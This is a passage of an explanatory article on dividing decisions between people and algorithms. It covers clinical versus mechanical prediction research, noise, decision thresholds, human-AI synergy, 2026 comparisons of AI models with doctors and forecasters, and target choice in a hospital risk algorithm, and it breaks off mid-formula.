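# Who should make the final decision, a person or an algorithm?

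## Ways to share a decision between a person and an algorithm

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a formula or computer program to decide a case or to advise the person who decides it. Courts use algorithms to predict whether a defendant will return for trial, hospitals to predict which patients will get worse, and shops to predict how much bread they will sell tomorrow. An algorithm can be a machine-learning model that engineers fit to thousands of past cases, or a sum that a clerk could do on paper.

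An agency that uses both a predictive model and experienced staff needs a way to decide cases on which they disagree. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives the example of Jones, an applicant to dental school. An equation predicts that he will do well, but the dean's committee looks at the same facts and predicts that he will do poorly. The school must either admit or reject him, so it cannot follow both predictions, even if it considers the two methods complementary. According to Grove and Meehl, the methods disagree in a sizable percentage of cases in most settings.

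The *final decision-maker* is the person or algorithm whose choice takes effect unless someone later appeals. In an *override*, a person replaces the algorithm's recommended decision with a different one.

### Prediction and decision

A prediction, such as "Jones will probably pass," is different from a decision, such as "admit Jones." People easily confuse the two because a risk score of "high" sounds like an instruction. But a prediction has no effect until someone attaches a rule to it, as *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues. In bail cases, the rule is often to release defendants whose risk is below a threshold. Even a fully automatic system contains such a rule, as *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) notes about risk scores in general.

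The right threshold depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant misses the court date, *L* the harm if the court releases him and he misses it, and *D* the harm of jailing someone who would have come. Release has an expected harm of *pL* and detention has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*D*, so detention is less harmful when *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *L*). The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, 20% if a missed date is four times as bad as a needless detention, and 80% if a needless detention is four times as bad as a missed date. A defendant with a 25% risk would be jailed only in the second case. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) mentions a real example from medicine, screening recommendations for colorectal cancer that imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to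 75.

So a judge who releases the 25% defendant against a 20% rule may be disagreeing with the algorithm about either of two things. She may think that the true risk is nearer 10%. Court records can eventually show whether she is right about that, at least for the defendants who go free. Or she may accept the 25% and care more about needless detention than the people who set the threshold did. No amount of accuracy data settles that disagreement, which is about values and about who has the authority to set them. Economists have a name for this side of the work: Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, call the process of working out the payoffs "judgment". In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) they locate it where nobody can write the objective down as code. (Psychologists use "clinical judgement" for something else, a way of predicting,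 which comes up below.)

An accurate prediction can still leave open what to do. A clinic that knows which patients are likely to miss their appointments could double-book their slots, which keeps the doctors busy but makes some patients wait, or it could phone those patients and offer them transport. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) uses no-show predictions to argue that the policy for acting on an estimate contains value judgements even when the estimate is accurate. *Triage Score* (2026) points out that a conventional risk score, which estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, cannot identify which people an intervention would help. Two patients may have the same score, but a reminder call would help the one who forgets appointments and do little for the one who has no way of getting there.

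Clinicians sometimes object to prediction altogether because their job is to change what happens. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who picks a treatment is already relying on a forecast that it will make a good outcome more likely. That seems right, but an organisation with only a conventional risk score lacks such a forecast, because the score does not predict what a treatment will do.

### Gathering facts and combining them

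Prediction has two steps, gathering the facts of the case and turning them into a forecast. *Clinical judgement* means doing the second step in one's head, in any profession, whether as a psychiatrist or a loan officer. *Mechanical combination* means doing it by a fixed rule, formula or model.

Grove and Meehl insist on distinguishing the kind of information from the method of combining it. A psychologist can weigh test scores impressionistically, and a formula can use a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn" if someone records it in a consistent form. An early scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy consisted largely of subjective observations like the nurse's, including psychiatrists' highly interpretive ratings of character.

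The distinction matters because people can be good at gathering information and poor at combining it. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked readers to compare two applicants for graduate study, one with an entrance-test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Most people would let a strength on one measure make up for a weakness on the other, which requires deciding how many test points a 0.4 difference in grade average is worth. Few judges know how widely each measure varies among applicants or how well either predicts success, so most have to guess.

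Dawes's sharpest illustration is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations ran the wrong way. But a regression model that combined the features the doctors had coded did predict survival. A formula can look better than it is on the cases that supplied its weights, but an earlier example was also tested on new cases. In a passage from Paul Meehl's 1954 book, included in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, skilled readers of social-work files rated several factors from a first interview. A crude index of those ratings correlated 0.62 with the clients' later progress, and a still substantial 0.52 on 47 new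 cases. The readers' own yes-or-no predictions from the same interviews did not predict progress, and the readers did not agree with one another.

An expert who no longer makes the final decision may therefore still be indispensable. In both examples, the formula had no inputs until a skilled person had looked at the biopsy or read the file. Dawes adds that people also choose which variables to record and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

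*Private information* means facts about a case that are available to a person but not to the algorithm, such as the smell of alcohol on a driver, a remark in the corridor, or a road closure that will keep customers out of a shop. It is the most obvious reason for letting a person overrule a model that is better on average, but it is easy to overstate how much of it the person has. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) examined the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which doctors use to grade patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Among patients with the same score, the physicians' decisions still helped to predict who would suffer an adverse event, and this held for most values of the score. The physicians therefore knew something that the score did not capture, although a richer model might have found some of it in the patient's record. The study limits this finding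 to this one score.

### Five arrangements

An organisation with both a model and a staff can share out the deciding in five main ways.

- The person decides alone. A dean's committee reads an applicant's file, talks it over and votes, with no score in front of it.
- The person decides with algorithmic advice. A bank employee sees an AI system's estimate of a customer's creditworthiness and then grants or refuses the loan.
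- The algorithm decides unless a person overrides it. A shop's stock system sends tomorrow's bread order to the bakery at six o'clock unless the manager changes it first.
- The algorithm decides finally. A spam filter removes a message from the inbox and nobody reviews the choice, though the user can later go looking for the message.
- The organisation divides the cases. An automatic passport gate lets most travellers through and sends the rest to an officer. This is *selective automation*: the algorithm decides some cases finally and people decide the others.

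The loan and the spam filter are examples from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) and its French edition, *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025).

The bank makes no loan until an employee acts, whereas the shop's bread arrives even if the manager does nothing. People often call the bank's arrangement a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve or make each decision after seeing an algorithm's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from a human "on the loop," who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, roughly as the shop manager does, and a human "over the loop," who sets the objectives and reviews overall performance.

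A person who formally makes the final decision may have little influence in practice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people often rubber-stamp what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skill to do otherwise. An employee who approves every recommendation in four seconds is the final decision-maker in name only. A person can also have more influence than the arrangement suggests. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the body that introduces an algorithm to serve its goals from the person who makes the final decisions using it. That person may work against the body's goals because she has different values or lacks information the body assumed she had. Using a benchmark dataset, the researchers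 found that she could significantly alter the results even if she was allowed to depart from only a limited number of recommendations.

### Augmentation and synergy

An organisation can use two standards to judge whether a person and an algorithm do well together. *Augmentation* means that the person with the algorithm does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the person with the algorithm does better than either alone. Augmentation often occurs without synergy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) expresses the conditions as probabilities. If *X* is the correct answer, *H* the person's own answer, *A* the algorithm's and *F* the final one, augmentation requires Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*). Synergy requires that and also Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*).

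A system can improve a person's decisions and still do worse than the algorithm alone. Suppose a benefits officer working alone gets 70% of yes-or-no cases right, the algorithm alone gets 80%, and the officer with the algorithm's advice gets 76%. This is augmentation, because the advice improves her accuracy by six points, but the agency would get four more cases in every hundred right by using the algorithm alone. A manager who compares only the officer's accuracy before and after she had the advice will miss this and call the system a success.

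The missing four points come from the officer's overrides. The algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases. If the officer overrides it in 14 of the 100, correcting five mistakes and spoiling nine correct answers, the total is 80 + 5 − 9 = 76. With eight good overrides and six bad ones, it would have been 82, which is synergy. When there are only two options and every error counts the same, the person has to be right in more than half of her overrides to improve on the algorithm.

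Real results fall on both sides of this line. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes tasks that other researchers ran with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

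Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the algorithm at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. The hypothesis fits their wider data. In their 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, people working with an algorithm did better on average than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI, though only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons included a measure of the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input, so the analysis provides little evidence about other arrangements.

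A person who gets advice from an algorithm can make worse decisions than the algorithm would alone. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), this happens to someone who treats the algorithm's view and her own as independent when both rest largely on the same facts, and so counts those facts twice. It never happens to someone who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. If a person does double-count, a good enough algorithm will always do better alone than she does with its advice. When the overlap is severe, this is true as soon as the algorithm is better than she is on her own.

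Augmentation, which measures how much better a person decides with the algorithm than without it, is still useful where ethics, safety or the law rules out full automation. In other settings, an organisation that reports only augmentation leaves out the comparison with the algorithm alone, which is the one most likely to reflect badly on it.

### The origin of the question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the question its modern form in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He gathered 16 to 20 studies, depending on the criteria for inclusion, that compared clinicians with formulas. Nearly all concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from serious mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, and Grove and Meehl later wrote that the exception had inflated statistics and should have counted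 as a tie. In 1954 Meehl thought it was too early to generalise broadly and wanted research into which situations suited which method. Later meta-analyses have mostly also found that formulas do as well as clinicians or better. One study in the book resembles the later work on hotel reviews. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 college freshmen, and when they knew the formula's prediction they tended to do worse than the formula (a result of borderline significance), but the poor predictors among them caught up with the good ones once they could use the actuarial table.

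Someone who must choose among the five arrangements today, or judge another person's choice, has these steps to take:

1. Learn where algorithms have predicted better than experts, and why.
2. Compare the staff and the algorithm fairly on the organisation's own cases.
3. Find out how people use algorithmic advice when they have the last word.
4. Measure whether their overrides improve the decisions.
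5. Test whether the staff know something that the algorithm does not.
6. Build what they know into the algorithm where that is possible.
7. Work out which cases to automate and which to leave to people.
8. Check what the law requires of the people who decide.
9. Settle when people keep the power to override, and under what rules.

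## Where algorithms have beaten experts, and why

The meta-analysis *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons of clinical judgement with mechanical prediction, whereas Meehl had about twenty in 1954. The predictions were about health and behaviour, from medical diagnoses to college grades. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better than clinical judgement in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly worse in 6–16%.

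At least 37% of the studies were near-ties, but the clear results mostly favored the formula. It was clearly better in at least a third of the studies, while the expert was clearly better in at most about one in six. The formula's advantage appeared whatever the task, even against experienced judges.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) looked only at mental health practitioners, drawing 92 comparisons between them and statistical formulas from 67 studies spanning 56 years. The formulas were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the 48 comparisons that met the strictest standards, so careless study design does not explain the advantage. The size of the advantage varied with factors including the type of prediction and the amount of information available.

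The main evidence on hiring and admissions comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013). It pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted how the same kind of applicant would do. The numbers below are correlations between prediction and result, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

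| Outcome | Mechanical combination | Clinical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas' correlations are already corrected for overfitting, since a formula predicts the cases used to set its weights better than it predicts new ones. With the strictest correction, the formulas no longer beat the experts on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not beat the formulas on any. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires 30% of its applicants and its managers combine the evidence in their heads instead of using a formula, it loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that its tests and interviews could have brought.

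The experts had the higher correlation in only one of the 25 samples. In that sample, from 1964, faculty ratings of 38 students correlated 0.74 with their later academic results, compared with 0.54 for the formula, but the faculty had a measure of earlier achievement that the formula did not use. Some of the formula's leads were very small. In a 1943 study, college counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the formula.

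### Noise

Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, between people or in one person over time. Organisations rarely notice it because usually only one person handles each case. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an insurance company that had several underwriters price the same risks independently. Its executives expected two underwriters to differ by around 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, as when one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700.

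These differences do not cancel out, because a quote that is too high loses the customer and a quote that is too low loses money on the policy. Errors also do not cancel out in mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy that averages the squared errors. Squaring makes all errors positive and gives large ones extra weight.

Let *θ* be the correct value in a case and *X* a judgement of it. Let *μ* be the average judgement that the same person or staff would reach if they judged the case many times. Any single error then has two parts:

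*X* − *θ* = (*μ* − *θ*) + (*X* − *μ*)

The first part is the bias, which is the same every time. The second is the scatter around the average judgement. If we square both sides and average over many judgements, the product of the two parts drops out because the scatter averages zero. What remains is

E[(*X* − *θ*)²] = (*μ* − *θ*)² + E[(*X* − *μ*)²]

or mean squared error = bias² + variance. The variance is the noise. If chance also affects the outcome itself, a third term appears, but it is the same for the expert and the rule and cannot change which of them wins.

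Suppose an insurance claim will cost $10,000 to settle. An experienced adjuster who saw the file on four different days would estimate $7,000, $9,000, $11,000 and $13,000. She is right on average, so her bias is zero. In thousands of dollars, her squared errors are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and her mean squared error is 5. A crude rule that always estimates $11,000 for such a claim has a bias of 1 and no variance, so its mean squared error is only 1, even though it is wrong every time. Her mean squared error would be lower than the rule's only if the rule were off by more than about $2,240, the square root of 5 in thousands.

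The company could also reduce the noise by averaging several adjusters' estimates. If their errors are independent, the average of five has a variance of 5 ÷ 5 = 1, which ties with the rule. Averaging six would beat the rule, but few organisations can put six people on every claim.

Consistency alone does not make a rule good. If a formula ignores something important, its predictions will be too high in some cases and too low in others, and consistency does not reduce those errors. The expert's variation might also reflect insight, if she departs from her usual approach exactly when a case calls for it.

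### Wrong weights, neglected base rates and missing feedback

Psychologists can test whether that variation contains insight with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. They first fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the facts of each case. Then they fit a second formula that predicts the expert's judgements from the same facts, which reveals the weights that she uses on average. Kuncel and colleagues use four quantities from this model:

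- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the best formula and the outcome.
- *G* is the correlation between the best formula's predictions and those of the formula fitted to the expert.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the expert's actual judgements and the formula fitted to her, so it measures her consistency.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it measures whether her departures from her own habits carry insight.

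Her accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the outcome, is then

*r* = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

If *C* is zero, the second term disappears. An expert with *G* = 0.8 and *R*ₛ = 0.8 would then turn a formula's 0.44 into 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28, which happens to be the gap in the table for job performance. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review of lens-model research in which *C* was typically zero or very small. An assessor who decides that one candidate's work history deserves extra weight is therefore usually making her prediction worse. (This is also why a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements tends to beat the expert.)

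Experts may give too much weight to vivid facts. Kuncel and colleagues suspect that assessors do this with a candidate's personality or demeanour, though they call for research to test this.

The *base rate*, how common an outcome is among all cases, is easy to neglect because it isn't in the case file. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a certain symptom appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. The symptom will then appear in 18 patients with the disease and 98 without it, so a patient who has the symptom has only a 16% chance of having the disease. A doctor who thinks of the symptom as 90% reliable will be far too confident. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) reports an experiment in which people judged from short descriptions whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer. Their answers hardly changed when the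 share of engineers in the group went from 30% to 70%. A formula fitted to past cases accounts for the base rate automatically, but it will be wrong in a new clinic where the disease is much rarer or more common.

People could learn better weights and base rates if they saw how their predictions turned out. A weather forecaster learns by the next evening whether it rained. An admissions committee may wait four years to learn how its students did, and it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. That would explain why experience helped the judges in the meta-analysis of 2000 so little. The people who fit a formula do not see the rejected applicants' results either, but they can compare its predictions with thousands of recorded outcomes at once.

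### Four objections to the record

In the hiring and admissions samples, experts mostly had the information they normally use, though they often object that such studies deny it to them. With one partial exception, Kuncel and colleagues never allowed the formula to use information that the experts lacked, and in many samples the experts had more. Some assessors had the results of interviews and practical exercises, and in one study they could revise their ratings after discussing the candidates with colleagues. In the 2000 meta-analysis, experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews. Grove and Meehl did count eight studies out of 136 in which clinicians beat the formula, which they attributed to a mixture of chance and the clinicians' additional data.

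A stronger objection is that the studies lean towards psychology, where outcomes are hard to predict and feedback is poor. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared simple diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement and concluded that the differences probably came from different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A rule that sends 40 of 100 patients for a scan will usually miss fewer blood clots than a doctor who sends 20, even if the rule is no better at telling who has one. A hospital that counts only missed diagnoses could therefore mistake a more cautious rule for a more accurate one.

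Formulas and experts are also often equally accurate, and then an organisation can choose between them on other grounds. A formula is usually cheaper and faster once it exists, which is an advantage for a lender with a million applications. A small school with forty applicants may prefer teachers who can explain their choice to a parent.

The last objection is that people can adapt when circumstances change and a formula cannot. Kuncel and colleagues reply that what makes someone good at a job has been quite stable over the decades, and that a weighted sum stays accurate unless a weight changes from positive to negative, which they say nobody has observed. Even then, an expert could give the formula new weights instead of replacing it. This is a good answer for hiring, but it is less convincing for a shop when the road outside suddenly closes and nobody has time to rebuild the model.

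### AI models and doctors

Most of the algorithms in these meta-analyses were simple formulas that needed a person to turn each case into numbers first. Current AI models can read case notes directly, and several tests in 2026 compared these models with doctors on whole cases.

The test closest to ordinary practice, published in *Science* in April 2026, used records from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that researchers asked an OpenAI reasoning model for a diagnosis at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission. Two experienced physicians diagnosed the same patients from the same records. *AI vs Doctors* (Divya, 2026) adds that there were 76 patients and that the doctors who graded the answers did not know which came from the AI. At arrival, when the records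 contained the least information, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 50–55% for the physicians. With more information, the model reached 82% and the physicians 70–79%.

With 76 patients, the model's lead at arrival, 67% to 55%, is about nine patients. Its later lead over the better physician, 82% to 79%, is only about two, so the result at arrival is more impressive. The physicians worked from text alone, without seeing or hearing the patient, so the objection about missing information applies more to this test than to the hiring studies. However, the text came from staff who had examined the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

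Microsoft tested a different skill, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. Its diagnostic system imitates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. The system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) puts its accuracy at 83%. The study is peer-reviewed. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

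All of this took place in a simulation with no live patients. A general physician would normally consult a specialist on a case this difficult, but in an early version of the study, which Microsoft's researchers released in 2025, the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. They solved about 20% of the cases, which is a weak standard for deciding who should diagnose real patients because the doctors had none of their usual help.

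Rare and puzzling cases are also a small part of medicine. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with four general AI models and a clinical system called Doctorina on 150 primary-care cases. For choosing diagnostic tests, the physicians scored 66.9 out of 100, and the AI systems scored between 72.1 (Gemini) and 90.3 (Opus). For initial treatment, the physicians scored 61.2, close to Gemini's 62.9 but well below Opus's 86.6. Doctorina scored about the same as Opus on both.

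The average scores don't show the difference in serious mistakes. The physicians' plans were rated "poor" or "very poor" in 20.7% of cases, against 4.7% for Opus and 14.0% for Gemini. A clinic that cares most about avoiding bad plans would therefore gain a lot from Opus and less from Gemini, so "AI beats doctors" is too coarse a summary. The scale is described in the study as exploratory, and the scores measure the quality of a plan on paper, not whether patients would have followed it or recovered faster.

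### AI models and forecasters

Forecasting gives a cleaner comparison than diagnosis because nobody knows the answer in advance and the outcome later shows who was right. Some earlier papers claimed that AI matched the best forecasters, but their tests used questions whose answers were already known. Those results may be unreliable, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, because information about the outcome can leak into what the AI reads.

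Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids that problem by running live tournaments in which AI bots cannot see the human forecasts. Its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The bots' head-to-head scores were, in order, −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where zero means the two sides did equally well and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the early 2026 tournament, the bots scored −1.25 over 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The humans were still slightly ahead, but chance could easily account for the difference.

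Individually, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, but the ranking adds up points, which penalises bots that skip questions. One bot answered only 71 of the 99 questions, and its average score would have put it fifth, though with a wide margin of error. Combining bots also helped by reducing the noise in their forecasts. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while combinations of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more bots eventually made the combination worse, because the later ones were weaker forecasters.

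In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

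The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournament successes to exhibition results. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI company, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

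The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

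Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions, though they normally work in teams and revise their answers. The company has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is serious, since teams reduce noise. The paper also questions whether the AI systems are forecasting at all or just copying market prices. In an earlier analysis by the institute, forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given.

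Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked this by comparing every entrant with the market price it received. As of August 2026, none of the 527 had beaten the price, after allowing for the number of tests, and 442 had done worse. Only Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came close. So the benchmark has not shown that the best AI or the best people add anything to the market price on these questions. An organisation whose questions have no market price, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver on time, can learn little from that part of the ranking.

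Cost now matters a lot because the accuracy is so close. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a business can get forecasts on hundreds of decisions too small to justify hiring a team.

Many of those decisions, however, depend on what would happen if the business, for example, raised a price or closed a branch. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that about a year before it was published, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like these, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, and the institute was preparing a new test to measure the gap.

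## Comparing people and algorithms on your own cases

An average over 136 studies cannot tell a particular court or clinic whether its own staff would beat its own model. The staff may be unusually good, or the model may predict the wrong thing. To find out, the organisation can compare both on the same past cases, taking these steps in order:

1. State the aim of the decision in words.
2. Choose the target, the outcome that the algorithm will predict.
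3. Price each kind of error.
4. Hold back test cases that nobody used to build the algorithm.
5. Compare the staff and the algorithm at the same rate of approval or release.

A mistake in the first two steps spoils all the later ones, and the accuracy figures will not reveal it.

### The aim and the target

The aim is what the organisation wants from the decision, such as giving extra nursing to the patients it would help most. The *target* is the measured outcome that the algorithm predicts, which may differ from the aim. Hospitals don't record how much each patient would benefit from extra nursing, so the algorithm's builders have to choose a target that hospitals do record.

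Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year. Costs seem a reasonable target because sick people usually cost more and insurers record costs carefully.

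The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The likely reasons include poor access to transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' bias. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that removed this gap in health, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

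The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only what each one was trained to predict. For each algorithm, the table shows the share of the patients' total costs and illness found in the 3% it ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
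| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three algorithms ranks first when the hospital grades it on the target it was trained to predict, but the one trained on total costs ranks last when the hospital grades it on illness.

The target also affects how the algorithm compares with the doctors. The patients who actually entered the programme, mostly on the decisions of doctors who had seen information from the original algorithm, made up 1.3% of the sample. They accounted for 2.9% of all costs and 3.3% of all chronic illnesses. If the hospital had given the same number of places to the patients with the highest predicted costs, it would have covered 10.0% of costs and 4.7% of illnesses. The cost algorithm therefore looks more than three times as good as the doctors on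 costs, but only about 1.4 times as good on illness. Most of its apparent lead came from grading it on its own target. (The doctors also had to follow eligibility rules and consider things that the data do not show, so even the smaller gap is not all error.)

The doctors did little to correct for the bad target. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

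Changing the target reduced the bias much more. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with costs. This reduced the measured bias by 84%. But even a count of chronic illnesses is an imperfect measure of who should get help, because the sickest patients are not always the ones a nurse can help most. Before choosing a target, an organisation can rank the same people by two or three plausible targets and check how many change position. If many do, the choice is a policy decision that the people responsible for the policy should make.

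### Decisions that are not prediction problems

A better target helps only if the decision depends on a prediction. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction, such as COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. In the 2024 version, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents and argued that these flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

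A forecast may not settle what to do, as with missed clinic appointments. A school may know which pupils are likely to drop out but not whether tutoring, money or a different timetable would keep them. The recorded outcome may also differ from the one that matters, as medical costs did, and the people a system is used on may differ from those in its training data. Many events in people's lives are hard to predict by any method, so even a good model will be wrong about many people, who often have no practical way to contest their scores. Wang and colleagues think better technology will not easily fix these problems.

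The best reply is that without the algorithm, someone must still decide whether to jail a defendant before trial, and that decision still depends largely on what he would do if released. The judge then makes the prediction in her head, where it is noisier and harder to check. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) draws lessons from criminal justice, where both algorithms and judges go wrong, and argues for improving the tools for building algorithms. The hospital study partly supports this argument, since changing what the algorithm was trained to predict removed most of the bias.

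This reply is convincing for bail, where the court chooses between a few fixed options and a forecast is clearly relevant. It is weaker for the school, which needs to know what kind of help works. It fails where a decision should not depend on the future, such as how much punishment an offender deserves for a past crime. You can tell these cases apart by imagining that the forecast is perfect. If the school knew exactly who would drop out but still did not know what to do, it would need a trial of different kinds of help, not a more accurate model.

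Despite the reply, Wang and colleagues are still right to demand that developers justify their systems, because developers usually have the data and the public does not. One way to do so is to compare a system fairly with the people who now decide. All four critics and several researchers who test algorithms in courts co-wrote a working paper with Liu, Raji and others (2025). The paper treats introducing a prediction system as an intervention, so researchers have to study its effects on decisions and outcomes as well as its accuracy.

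### The price of each error

If the decision does depend on a prediction, there are two ways to get it wrong. A *false negative* is a missed danger, such as releasing a defendant who then commits a crime. A *false positive* is a false alarm, such as jailing a defendant who would have behaved. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set the cost of a false negative at 1 and let *ℓ* be the cost of a false positive. The total cost is then

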